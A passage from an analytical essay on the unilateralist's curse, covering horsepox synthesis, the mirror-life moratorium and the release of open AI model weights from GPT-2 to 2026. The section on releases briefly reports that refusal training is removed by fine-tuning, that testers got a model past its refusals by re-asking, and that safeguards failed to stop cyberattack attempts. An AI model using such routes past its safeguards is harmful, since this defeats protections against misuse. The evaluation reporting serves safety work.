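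The DNA cost the team only about $100,000, and making the virus from scratch gave Tonix more commercial freedom than it might have had with a sample owned by someone else. Lederman's remark suggests that he would have stopped if he had known more, but this commercial advantage suggests that he might have gone on. Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the claimed benefits had a weak scientific foundation and that the business case for a licensed vaccine was weaker still. If he is right, Tonix overestimated both its own likely profit and the public's gain, a mistake that better advice could at least correct.

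### Lewis's question

In *Horsepox synthesis* (February 2018), Gregory Lewis of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked whether the horsepox project was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He pointed out that if a line of research ought to be left alone, one scientist in a hundred pursuing it is enough, in theory, for the consequences to be unconscionable.

In the model, this risk is high even when each person is very reliable. If each of a hundred scientists has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A 1% error rate corresponds to a step with V* of about −2.3, which is clearly harmful by the standards of the earlier table.

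Whether horsepox fits the unilateralist's curse depends partly on how many people could have made it. DiEuliis and Gronvall write that nobody had doubted that scientists could make a virus of any size since 2010, when another team synthesised a much larger bacterial genome. But the work still took unusual skill, so the number of capable laboratories was probably well below a hundred. There is also no public evidence that other poxvirus experts had considered the same project and rejected it as too dangerous. Some may never have thought of it, or may have seen no use for horsepox.

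Evans fits the role of the optimist better than Austin does, because he had thought about the danger. His paper described the work as "clearly an example of dual-use research". He also belonged to a committee of people who knew the subject and met regularly to discuss it, which is more than most actors in a unilateralist situation have. He should have asked them first under any of the deference norms. The committee might have approved, since some virologists did not consider the synthesis a major technical advance. It might also have told him that the CDC would share its sample.

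The decision to publish is a clearer case of the curse than the decision to do the experiment, because by then other people had formed a view. Some scientists and public health experts wrote to the publisher asking it not to print the paper. The publisher replied that an internal committee had reviewed the paper and that it would publish. It has not released the committee's deliberations, so outsiders can't tell whether the members considered the objections and had good reasons to reject them.

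Inglesby notes that several journals might reject a dangerous paper, but it takes only one to publish it. Submitting a paper to one journal after another therefore creates a unilateralist situation even if every editor tries to be careful. If three journals independently judge a paper with V* = −1 and each is as accurate as an actor in the model, at least one will accept it 40% of the time, compared with 16% for a single journal. This may overstate the problem in the horsepox case, because the two earlier journals may have rejected the paper for reasons unrelated to security. But the third journal could have made a better-informed decision if it had known those reasons.

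Tonix could have tested horsepox as a vaccine without publishing the method for making it. This weakens the defence that the medical benefits justified the risk, since most of those benefits would have come from having the virus, while most of the risk came from the published method.

### How much the paper added

The strongest defence of the project is that it changed very little. Before the horsepox paper came out, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work was technically difficult and would remain so after publication, which would rule out some attackers. After reading the paper, DiEuliis and Gronvall reached a similar view. They did not consider it a recipe for smallpox, because much of the information was already available and only people with considerable expertise could use the rest. They expected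 health authorities to detect any return of smallpox quickly, and the United States had enough vaccine for most of its population.

Inglesby disagreed on nearly every point. He thought the paper would be useful to a group determined to make smallpox, and quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, who said it contained things he would not have known how to do. He wrote that almost nobody alive is immune to smallpox and that governments hold limited vaccine reserves, mostly in a few countries. He thought an epidemic could become a global catastrophe. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) says the research "crosses a red line" because the same techniques apply directly to smallpox.

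Gronvall and Inglesby worked at the same centre at Johns Hopkins, read the same paper, and both wanted to prevent epidemics. Neither had any obvious stake in Tonix. Their sharp disagreement suggests that estimates of the value of this step varied widely among well-informed, well-meaning people, which makes the curse severe. It also suggests that Evans's view was not a fringe one. An honest vote might have been close, in which case the size of the majority required would matter a good deal.

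The main factual dispute is how much the paper adds to what a dangerous person could already do. Lewis and colleagues, who include Gronvall, treat this as the right test for any hazardous finding, but they also advise asking how the danger will change as techniques become cheaper. Nobody can withdraw a published method, so people with the tools of 2030 or 2040 will also read it. DiEuliis and Gronvall's reassurance in 2018 depended heavily on the work being difficult, and it was bound to get easier. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one.

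The researchers answered that exploring new vaccines was reasonable when experts did not agree on whether the world needed one, and that the two official laboratories were still using smallpox virus for vaccine research. Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research* argued that the debate had concentrated on risks, and that public health researchers had said almost nothing about whether horsepox might make a better vaccine. Public health researchers might have judged the idea very differently from the security experts, and their silence left the review of benefits mostly to Tonix and its critics.

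Public criticism also did harm. Esvelt's *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) describes how the published methods led to press coverage that spelled out the implications, so the argument about the danger spread the dangerous information more widely. Critics who want a group to deliberate about a hazard before publication therefore need a private way to raise it. After publication there is less to protect, but malicious people can still learn from a loud condemnation which papers to read.

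Some evidence suggests that other laboratories' restraint was fragile. By early 2020 Tonix had also synthesised vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccines. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that almost nobody seemed to care. Vaccinia is a familiar laboratory virus, so its synthesis may well have been less alarming than that of horsepox. But if making such viruses for useful purposes becomes routine, more people will be able to make smallpox, and each of them will have to choose not to.

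### What a funding rule can reach

A rule attached to American grants would not have stopped Evans, who worked in Canada with private money. DiEuliis and Gronvall note that the American dual-use rules of the time would not necessarily have covered horsepox even in an American laboratory, because it was not on the list of regulated pathogens. Inglesby could not tell whether the 2017 review would have slowed or stopped the project. In *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk*, Epstein (2023) used horsepox to introduce the same gap in oversight.

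The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. Recreating an extinct virus is now on the list of prohibited outcomes, and institutions that take federal life sciences money must report relevant research that other sponsors pay for. They don't have to stop it, although the government strongly encourages them to. The government only advises institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting grants later. It says in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all such research by American organisations. In mid-November, officials were still only planning to explore this, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026).

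The policy also mainly covers experiments, while the greatest risk in the horsepox case came from a publication. Journals "could consider" stricter review of manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, but they are not required to. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country or institution that the government has listed as a concern.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a second policy, on companies that sell synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers will have to buy only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, screen orders for dangerous sequences and report the ones they flag. The rules also cover machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, and take full effect in October 2027. The policy puts a check before the experiment, made by someone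 with no stake in the result, and it might have prompted somebody to question the horsepox order.

Privately funded buyers can still go to a supplier that does not take part. Companies that screen compete with companies that avoid the expense, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to require every supplier to screen. Bills in both chambers would do so, but neither had passed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that the agency responsible had little time and no assured budget. Gronvall pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States.

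Restricting funding in one country still reduces the total risk somewhat. Suppose that twenty laboratories could carry out a harmful experiment with V* = −1, and that American grants support fifteen of them. If all twenty follow their own estimates, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 97%. If the fifteen stop, it falls to 58%. The remaining risk comes from five laboratories that may be the least supervised, and the reduction disappears if the other fifteen find new sponsors or their researchers move.

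The flu experiments show that the United States can extend its rules abroad through research funding, since it had helped pay for work by scientists with laboratories in Rotterdam and Tokyo. The 2026 policy uses that influence by requiring foreign grantees to meet American safety standards and barring funding for research in countries of concern. But a laboratory that loses its grant no longer has that reason to comply. Nobody seems to have measured how much work has moved elsewhere since 2014, which would be difficult because privately funded research often leaves no public record until it is published.

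## Mirror bacteria: stopping before anyone can build them

American officials restricted work like the flu and horsepox experiments only after laboratories had done it. With mirror bacteria, biologists asked for a halt at least ten years before they expected anyone to be able to make them.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life almost always uses the same form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be a cell made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, and evolution can't produce one, because it would have to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If one escaped,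 it might cause fatal infections in a wide range of species and spread as rabbits did in Australia. Doctors might develop drugs for people, but nobody could treat all the world's wild animals and plants.

### The December 2024 warning

In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* by 38 scientists, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The scientists worked in nine countries, including China and the United States. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, count two Nobel laureates in the group. Most of the scientists had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, but became worried after examining the evidence for a 299-page technical report.

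Several had wanted to build such cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute started working towards a mirror cell around 2018, as they recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. George Church, another of the 38, had co-written the book *Regenesis*. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the book proposed mirror life as a contained system that would not interact with other organisms. That isolation was supposed to make it safe, but it would also make mirror life hard for other organisms to fight.

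"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders say publicly that they won't pay for it. The recommendation covered bacteria designed to survive only in a laboratory, because someone could later remove the safeguards or repeat the work without them. The paper also recommended preventing anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some ingredients. It asked for no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which chemists are developing as drugs, and supported continuing much of the research on synthetic cells.

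### From an article to policy

The warning spread quickly among scientists and official advisers. After the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester that year. Another took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to KZ24 News, a Russian-language news site.

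Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's commission on biological safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) give a chronology of other responses in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. UNESCO's bioethics committee mentioned the risks in a 2025 report, and in February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and NTI jointly called for international frameworks. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief, *Mirror Life*, recommending a global forum to agree on "red lines" before mirror life becomes feasible.

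Funders have responded less uniformly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have confirmed they won't support research aimed at creating mirror life, but Britain's main public funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

None of these statements binds a laboratory that has its own money, and no country appears to have passed a law specifically against building mirror bacteria. KZ24 News reports that in July 2026 RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone in the world from creating mirror life. RBC-Ukraine reports that American government documents on high-risk research now mention "mirror organisms", and that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss a ban when they met in September, but it gives no outcome. Neither claim has been firmly confirmed.

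### Doubts about the danger

Nobody has tested a mirror bacterium, so every estimate of the danger relies on experiments with separate mirror molecules and on general biology. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes such molecules, thinks the results may not apply to a whole bacterium. Zhu (2025) points out that one would also contain complex sugars, whose handedness in nature is less uniform than that of proteins and DNA. These might provoke a stronger immune response than the isolated molecules do. According to KZ24 News, British scientific advisers have noted that a reversed structure could also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

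A US National Academies committee was also cautious about the claims. In *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), it called the concerns hypothetical and wrote that the main issue was "uncertainty rather than demonstrated hazard". It expected mirror cells to have trouble finding usable nutrients outside a laboratory, and thought the risk would depend more on what an organism could do than on its handedness. The committee reached this milder conclusion with Adamala, who had helped raise the alarm, listed among its members.

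Adamala and colleagues concede that their analysis is uncertain, but argue that even a mirror bacterium able to infect fewer species, or to survive in only some ecosystems, could do unprecedented and irreversible harm. They also argue that chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways, so little would be lost by giving up the bacterium. If both points are right, a fairly small chance of disaster is enough to justify not building one. The argument is weaker for earlier steps in the research, where the benefits are larger and the danger is more remote.

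The condition for lifting the halt is harder to defend. According to the record of a January 2025 expert meeting chaired by the UK's Chief Scientific Adviser, which MacKenzie and colleagues quote, many of the risks will remain unclear unless mirror life exists. The National Academies committee likewise thought that testing whether mirror organisms resist natural enemies would require a working mirror system. Scientists can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without building a cell, and reassuring results would remove part of the case for a halt. But such studies could hardly show that a mirror bacterium would fail to spread in soil or seawater. The halt could therefore last indefinitely, and, as with the 2015 statement on gene editing, nobody has the job of deciding when the evidence is good enough.

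### Where the line should fall

BBC Science Focus quotes Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Zhu himself writes that prohibiting molecules or organisms that could endanger people or the environment should be uncontroversial. Scientists disagree mainly about how far short of a finished organism research should stop.

| Where to stop | Who has proposed it | What it would affect now |
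|---|---|---|
| Any living mirror organism | Adamala and colleagues, and the signers of the 2025 entreaty | No known project |
| A complete mirror genome or set of proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Nothing that anyone can yet make |
| A mirror ribosome | Some scientists, according to WHO | Zhu's project, which began in 2016 |
| No line until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell | Zhu | Nothing before then |

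Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins. Zhu expects a simplified mirror version to speed up drug discovery by producing many mirror molecules for testing. Developers are already working on dozens of possible mirror-molecule drugs, which tend to last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response. Zhu says his version would make only short chains and small proteins, and that it is still years away. But a living mirror cell would also need to make proteins, so the mirror ribosome is a good example of dual-use research. A ban on it would set Zhu back far more than a ban on mirror bacteria set back people who had dropped that goal, such as Adamala and Glass, who could go on building synthetic cells.

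That gives Zhu a stake in where the limits are set, but he also argues from history, comparing early limits on mirror biology to banning alternating current before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning long before anyone could use it to produce insulin. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, also warned against restricting research too early, according to Futurism. J. H. Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, add that permanently banning a technology with possible benefits could itself be harmful. They recommend decision points, at which researchers would stop and consider whether to go further. Two of them, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the 2024 article, so that article's supporters do not all want the same kind of restraint.

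Zhu's cloning example also supports the other side. Biologists halted some cloning experiments in 1974, but within a few years companies were racing to clone the insulin gene. The pause was short and specific, and it did little damage. Zhu does have reason to fear an open-ended pause that funders interpret broadly.

Zhu proposes a single checkpoint, the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror version would be much harder to build, so he thinks governments would still have time to write rules, and would know more when they did. When he wrote this in September 2025, nobody knew how to assemble such a cell. By July 2026 a University of Minnesota team had announced simple synthetic cells that feed, grow and reproduce, according to Frueh in *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells*. Whether those cells meet Zhu's definition is debatable, and no official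 body is responsible for deciding. If they do, the checkpoint was reached within a year, with no rules yet in place. It is risky to assume that governments will still have time, since American officials took eight years to respond to horsepox.

More evidence may not settle the disagreement. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, two founding members of the US biosecurity advisory board recall that well-meaning, informed people often could not agree about engineered flu, because weighing risks and benefits involves questions of value. They propose that researchers answer a set of questions before any dangerous experiment, including whether it addresses a problem that must be solved to protect humanity from a significant threat. Building a mirror bacterium fails that test at present, though building a mirror ribosome might pass if it led to new medicines.

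### What early agreement achieved

The 2024 authors acted early enough to avoid the delay that Szilard had feared in 1935. Nobody yet had a mirror bacterium to publish, a company that depended on one, or a rival close to making one. Joliot's replacement argument had little force because no laboratory could build one.

Biologists who had planned to build mirror cells presumably had some of the highest estimates of the project's value. Their estimates fell after they examined the evidence with immunologists and ecologists, who knew things they did not. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of collective deliberation. It happened here before anyone could build the cells, whereas in the flu case it came too late.

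However, the 38 signatures are weaker evidence than 38 independent opinions. The signatories relied on the same technical report, so any mistake in it would affect all of them. The German review helps with this problem, though it assessed the same analysis. Also, scientists who were not persuaded by the analysis would not have signed.

It is also unclear whether the halt is complete. The two writers in *Think Global Health* knew of nobody who still aimed to create mirror life, and believed that all work towards mirror bacteria had stopped. But a few months later, Nautilus' *What to Know About Mirror Life* (2025) reported that some laboratories wanted to build mirror cells. This may refer to laboratories that make mirror parts, which are easy to confuse with laboratories trying to build whole cells. If observers can't tell the two kinds apart, they will have trouble noticing a breach.

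### What would test the agreement

The UN advisers expect continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, so more people might try. To take an invented example, suppose one laboratory becomes able to build a mirror bacterium, the number of capable laboratories doubles every two years, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going ahead in any year. The chance that somebody builds one would be 6% over the first ten years and 87% over twenty. If each laboratory were half as likely to go ahead, the twenty-year risk would still be 64%. With the original one-in-a-thousand chance but a doubling only every four years, it would be 12%.

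In the long run, keeping the work difficult is therefore more important than persuading scientists. Adamala and colleagues wanted anyone trying to make mirror bacteria to face several expensive and time-consuming steps, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. These measures are more effective the earlier in the process they apply, but they also come closer to restricting the research that Zhu wants to protect.

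A new benefit might strain the agreement more than falling costs. So far scientists have given up something they didn't much need. But the National Academies committee imagined a mirror version of a common ocean microbe that would absorb carbon dioxide and slow global warming. A government badly threatened by climate change might sincerely judge that worth the risk after everyone else had declined, like the twentieth nation that sprays aerosols. It could also point out, as *Regenesis* did, that a mirror organism is isolated from the rest of life. The government's scientists might never have joined the discussions that changed Adamala's and Glass's minds.

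Some future builders may not mean well. An article in *Think Global Health* warns of an extremist group that wants to cause as much harm as possible, and concludes that scientific self-restraint is not enough. Experts at the British meeting also warned that bad actors could ignore an international agreement.

Enforcement would require a way to find mirror organisms, and the British experts noted that existing health surveillance detects only molecules of natural handedness. MacKenzie and colleagues propose a test using fluorescent dyes, whose light would twist differently when they bind to mirror molecules, and suggest that inspectors could use it to check compliance with a future law. Nobody has yet shown that the full test works, but researchers could develop it safely on ordinary cells because some natural DNA already twists the opposite way.

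## Publishing AI model weights, from GPT-2 to 2026

Biologists could agree not to build mirror bacteria partly because nobody had built any. Agreement is harder for AI developers, because several companies can already publish a powerful model and each decides for itself whether to do so. They publish a model by releasing its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which determine its output. Once a model has open weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies.

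Researchers first argued seriously about withholding weights in 2019, over a model that is very weak by the standards of 2026.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text in plausible English. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI published only the smallest, with 124 million, because it feared people would use the full model to automate false news, spam and fake accounts. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong one, but expected AI researchers to eventually need norms for publishing risky work.

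OpenAI knew that others could copy GPT-2. It thought a slow release would limit how many organisations did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement by the count of Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academics who worked on language reacted mostly negatively to the decision. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity.

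In June a student, Connor Leahy, announced that he had trained his own model with 1.5 billion weights and planned to publish them on 1 July. Google had given him free computing time through a programme for researchers, and he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He gave his reasons for publishing in a long essay, including that the technology might teach people to deal better with misinformation online, and asked anyone who disagreed to change his mind.

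According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post that shares its title with Leahy's later explanation, OpenAI contacted him almost immediately, and three of its staff talked with him for an hour. He learned that they had debated the risks more than their announcement suggested, but he still meant to publish. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Shlegeris argued that GPT-2 itself might not matter much, but that one day somebody would build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. Six days after his first essay, Leahy said he would keep the model to himself. The post praises this as the way to avoid the unilateralist's curse.

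Leahy gave up little by withholding his model, because it was a poor copy of GPT-2. He reported in an *Addendum* that its error scores were two to thirteen times as high as GPT-2's on three standard tests of predicting text. He thought it less dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He still withheld it, because somebody might use it to build a better model faster and because publishing it would have undermined his message. Commenters on LessWrong called the gesture symbolic, and one suspected that the attention of prestigious people had mattered more than their arguments.

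Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, reached the opposite conclusion. They published their own copy in August, soon after OpenAI had released a version with 774 million weights. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explained that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy. They had copied it with no previous experience of language models and about $50,000 worth of computing time, provided by Google, so a great many other people could copy it too. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for countering text that such models generate, so publishing one would help defenders. They had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success.

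### What the GPT-2 episode showed

Leahy's restraint is a rare documented case of someone in a unilateralist situation giving way while still disagreeing about the release itself. He kept his model private, but as in the aerosol story, one person's refusal did not stop someone else from going ahead, and the Brown copy appeared only about two months later.

Leahy's norm also differed from the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues propose. He reported that many people who wrote to him, perhaps most, supported publication, but he gave way out of respect for a developer's safety concern, whether or not the concern was right. As a general rule, that would give the most worried developer a veto, as in the spoiler cases. Such a veto is sensible when it delays a release by a few months, but it would be hard to defend if it blocked a useful release for years.

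Both replications used free computing time from Google. Leahy thanked the company for not requiring rigorous applications. A reviewer at Google could have asked both teams to wait, much as Breit's committee asked physicists to do in 1940, even without knowing who else was working on a copy.

The episode is much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI was right to worry. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that anyone could by then train a comparable model for about $20, and that much larger ones were freely available. Jack Clark, who had talked to Leahy on OpenAI's behalf, concluded that year, in Willison's summary, that a person can be right about what is coming and still get the timing badly wrong. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, said that the company had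 rewritten the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" in its later account of the episode.

The harmless outcome is only weak evidence that the caution was foolish, since outsiders could not test the full model in February 2019, and it is no evidence about models that can do serious damage. In the unilateralist's curse model, the value of publishing GPT-2 was probably close to zero, whether positive or negative, so Leahy's decision to withhold his replication and the Brown students' decision to publish theirs could not have mattered much.

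The more lasting result concerned norms. For his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane interviewed 42 people in AI research between 2019 and 2021 about this and later attempts to control the sharing of models. He found some minor successes but slow progress, because researchers and their institutions resisted. They saw publishing code and weights as part of being a good scientist.

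### Why developers cannot recall a release

With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weakness or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control.

Developers also build safeguards into the model by training it to refuse harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that users can weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for something harmless. Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues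 mention allegations that Chinese military projects used models from the American company Meta, although the licence prohibited it.

Getting past a model's refusals often takes no fine-tuning. When AISI gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cyber tasks, the model refused a few, and the testers got it to comply by asking again.

Not everyone can use published weights equally well. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A small hospital can download the file but will struggle to use it. A criminal group with money could rent the hardware, and the file will still be available when hardware is cheaper. Even safeguards that an expert can remove may stop casual users who don't try to remove them, so publishing a model with them is somewhat safer than without.

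### Who can release a strong model, and how far behind they are

In 2026, three Chinese developers published the weights of models that came fairly close to the best closed models, at least in the areas governments have tested. American and French companies have also published weights, usually of models weaker than the leading closed ones.

| Developer | Example of an open-weight release | What is known about it |
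|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, China | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Stronger at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, clearly weaker than the best closed models |
| Zhipu AI, China | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four to seven months behind closed models at cyber tasks |
| DeepSeek, China | V4-Pro, April 2026 | About five months behind on short cyber tasks, further behind on long ones |
| OpenAI, United States | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Close to OpenAI's best closed model of the time on some biology questions |
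| Meta, United States | Llama 4, 2025 | No public assessment against Meta's own safety framework |

The French company Mistral also publishes weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stronger models than any of these but keep the weights private, and each company could publish them whenever it chose.

AISI estimated the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as an open one and counting the months between their release dates. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

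These figures cover only cyber ability. AISI trusts the network simulation less than the short tasks because it used few simulations and could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long task. AISI also says that its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But the comparison ends before two closed models from April 2026 made unusually large gains, and AISI does not claim that open models will match those gains as quickly.

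Estimates of the general lag are longer and older. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch report, which Özcan and colleagues cite, estimated 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

Kimi K3 arrived after AISI's comparison. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though without active defenders. Given 41 real flaws in a web browser's code, it never took full control of the target, whereas the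 strongest models did so in about half the cases. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

The gap matters less because weaker models are cheaper to run, so an attacker using one can afford many more attempts. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with a closed model from the winter of 2025–26, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

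### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. US officials reacted within days. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models' outputs to train its own, a technique called distillation. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions against companies that do this, and some officials reportedly wanted to ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China has rejected such accusations.

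On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, led the effort. Early coverage, such as PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), counted 77 signatories. The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270.

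The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. They argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on published models without paying for the most expensive ones, and that competition spreads the gains from AI instead of leaving them "concentrated in a few hands". Customers who run a model themselves keep control of their data, and a supplier cannot later withdraw their access.

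The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and cannot easily trace modified copies. But the signatories think attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models are not safe by default, since they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that publishing models lets many researchers look for weaknesses. The signatories ask the government to fund computing and shared data, avoid "premature restrictions", and treat distillation as a normal technique, with targeted laws for unlawful cases.

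Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, was the only leading laboratory not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*.

Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models, and he called models without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, a risk he thinks is the same whether or not the weights are public. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not do what their makers intend. Open weights can make those dangers worse, but he said that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because they are unlikely to be the attackers.

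He proposed instead to keep advanced chips out of China, to stop large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

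Neither side wants a ban on open weights, and both want targeted rules on distillation. They disagree about when evidence of danger should be required. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for most products, because the maker can recall them, but it is a poor rule for weights, which nobody can recall after release. Amodei's rule also has a problem, because tests rarely settle whether a model is dangerous.

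American executives had argued for three days about what their government should allow, but the decision to publish Kimi K3's weights was up to Moonshot, a company in Beijing. Moonshot published them on the day Amodei replied.

### The replacement argument

Joliot told Szilard in 1939 that withholding his own results would be useless because other laboratories were working on the same question. AI developers can make the same argument about any model that a rival is close to matching, and they have better reason to, because they can see how close the rival is.

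Researchers usually discuss this in terms of marginal risk, which Zhang describes as the danger a model adds beyond what is already available. If an equally capable model is already public, releasing another adds almost no risk. OpenAI reasoned this way before it published gpt-oss in 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous in biology as possible, and found that it came close to the company's best closed model on some tests. Other open models did about as well, so OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible.

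The approach is sound, but its result depends on the baseline, and Zhang notes that developers often have trouble agreeing on one. A developer can compare its model with other open models, with closed ones that anyone can pay to use, or with a world that has neither. Small increases in risk can also add up without any single release failing the test. If each release makes misuse 5% easier than the last, misuse is about twice as easy after fifteen releases.

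It matters a good deal whether a substitute is already public or only expected. When Brown's students published their copy, no full-strength GPT-2 was public, though OpenAI had said it might release more. Kimi K3 was better at cyber tasks than the strongest open model of the month before, so in that respect Moonshot could claim only that its users would soon have an equivalent, not that they already had one. By AISI's figures, "soon" means some months, which is the time defenders have to prepare.

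Commey's paper asks who would use those months. He describes a laboratory with a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and compares four policies:

- keep the model behind controlled access;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later;
- publish it at once with safeguards;
- publish it at once with almost none.

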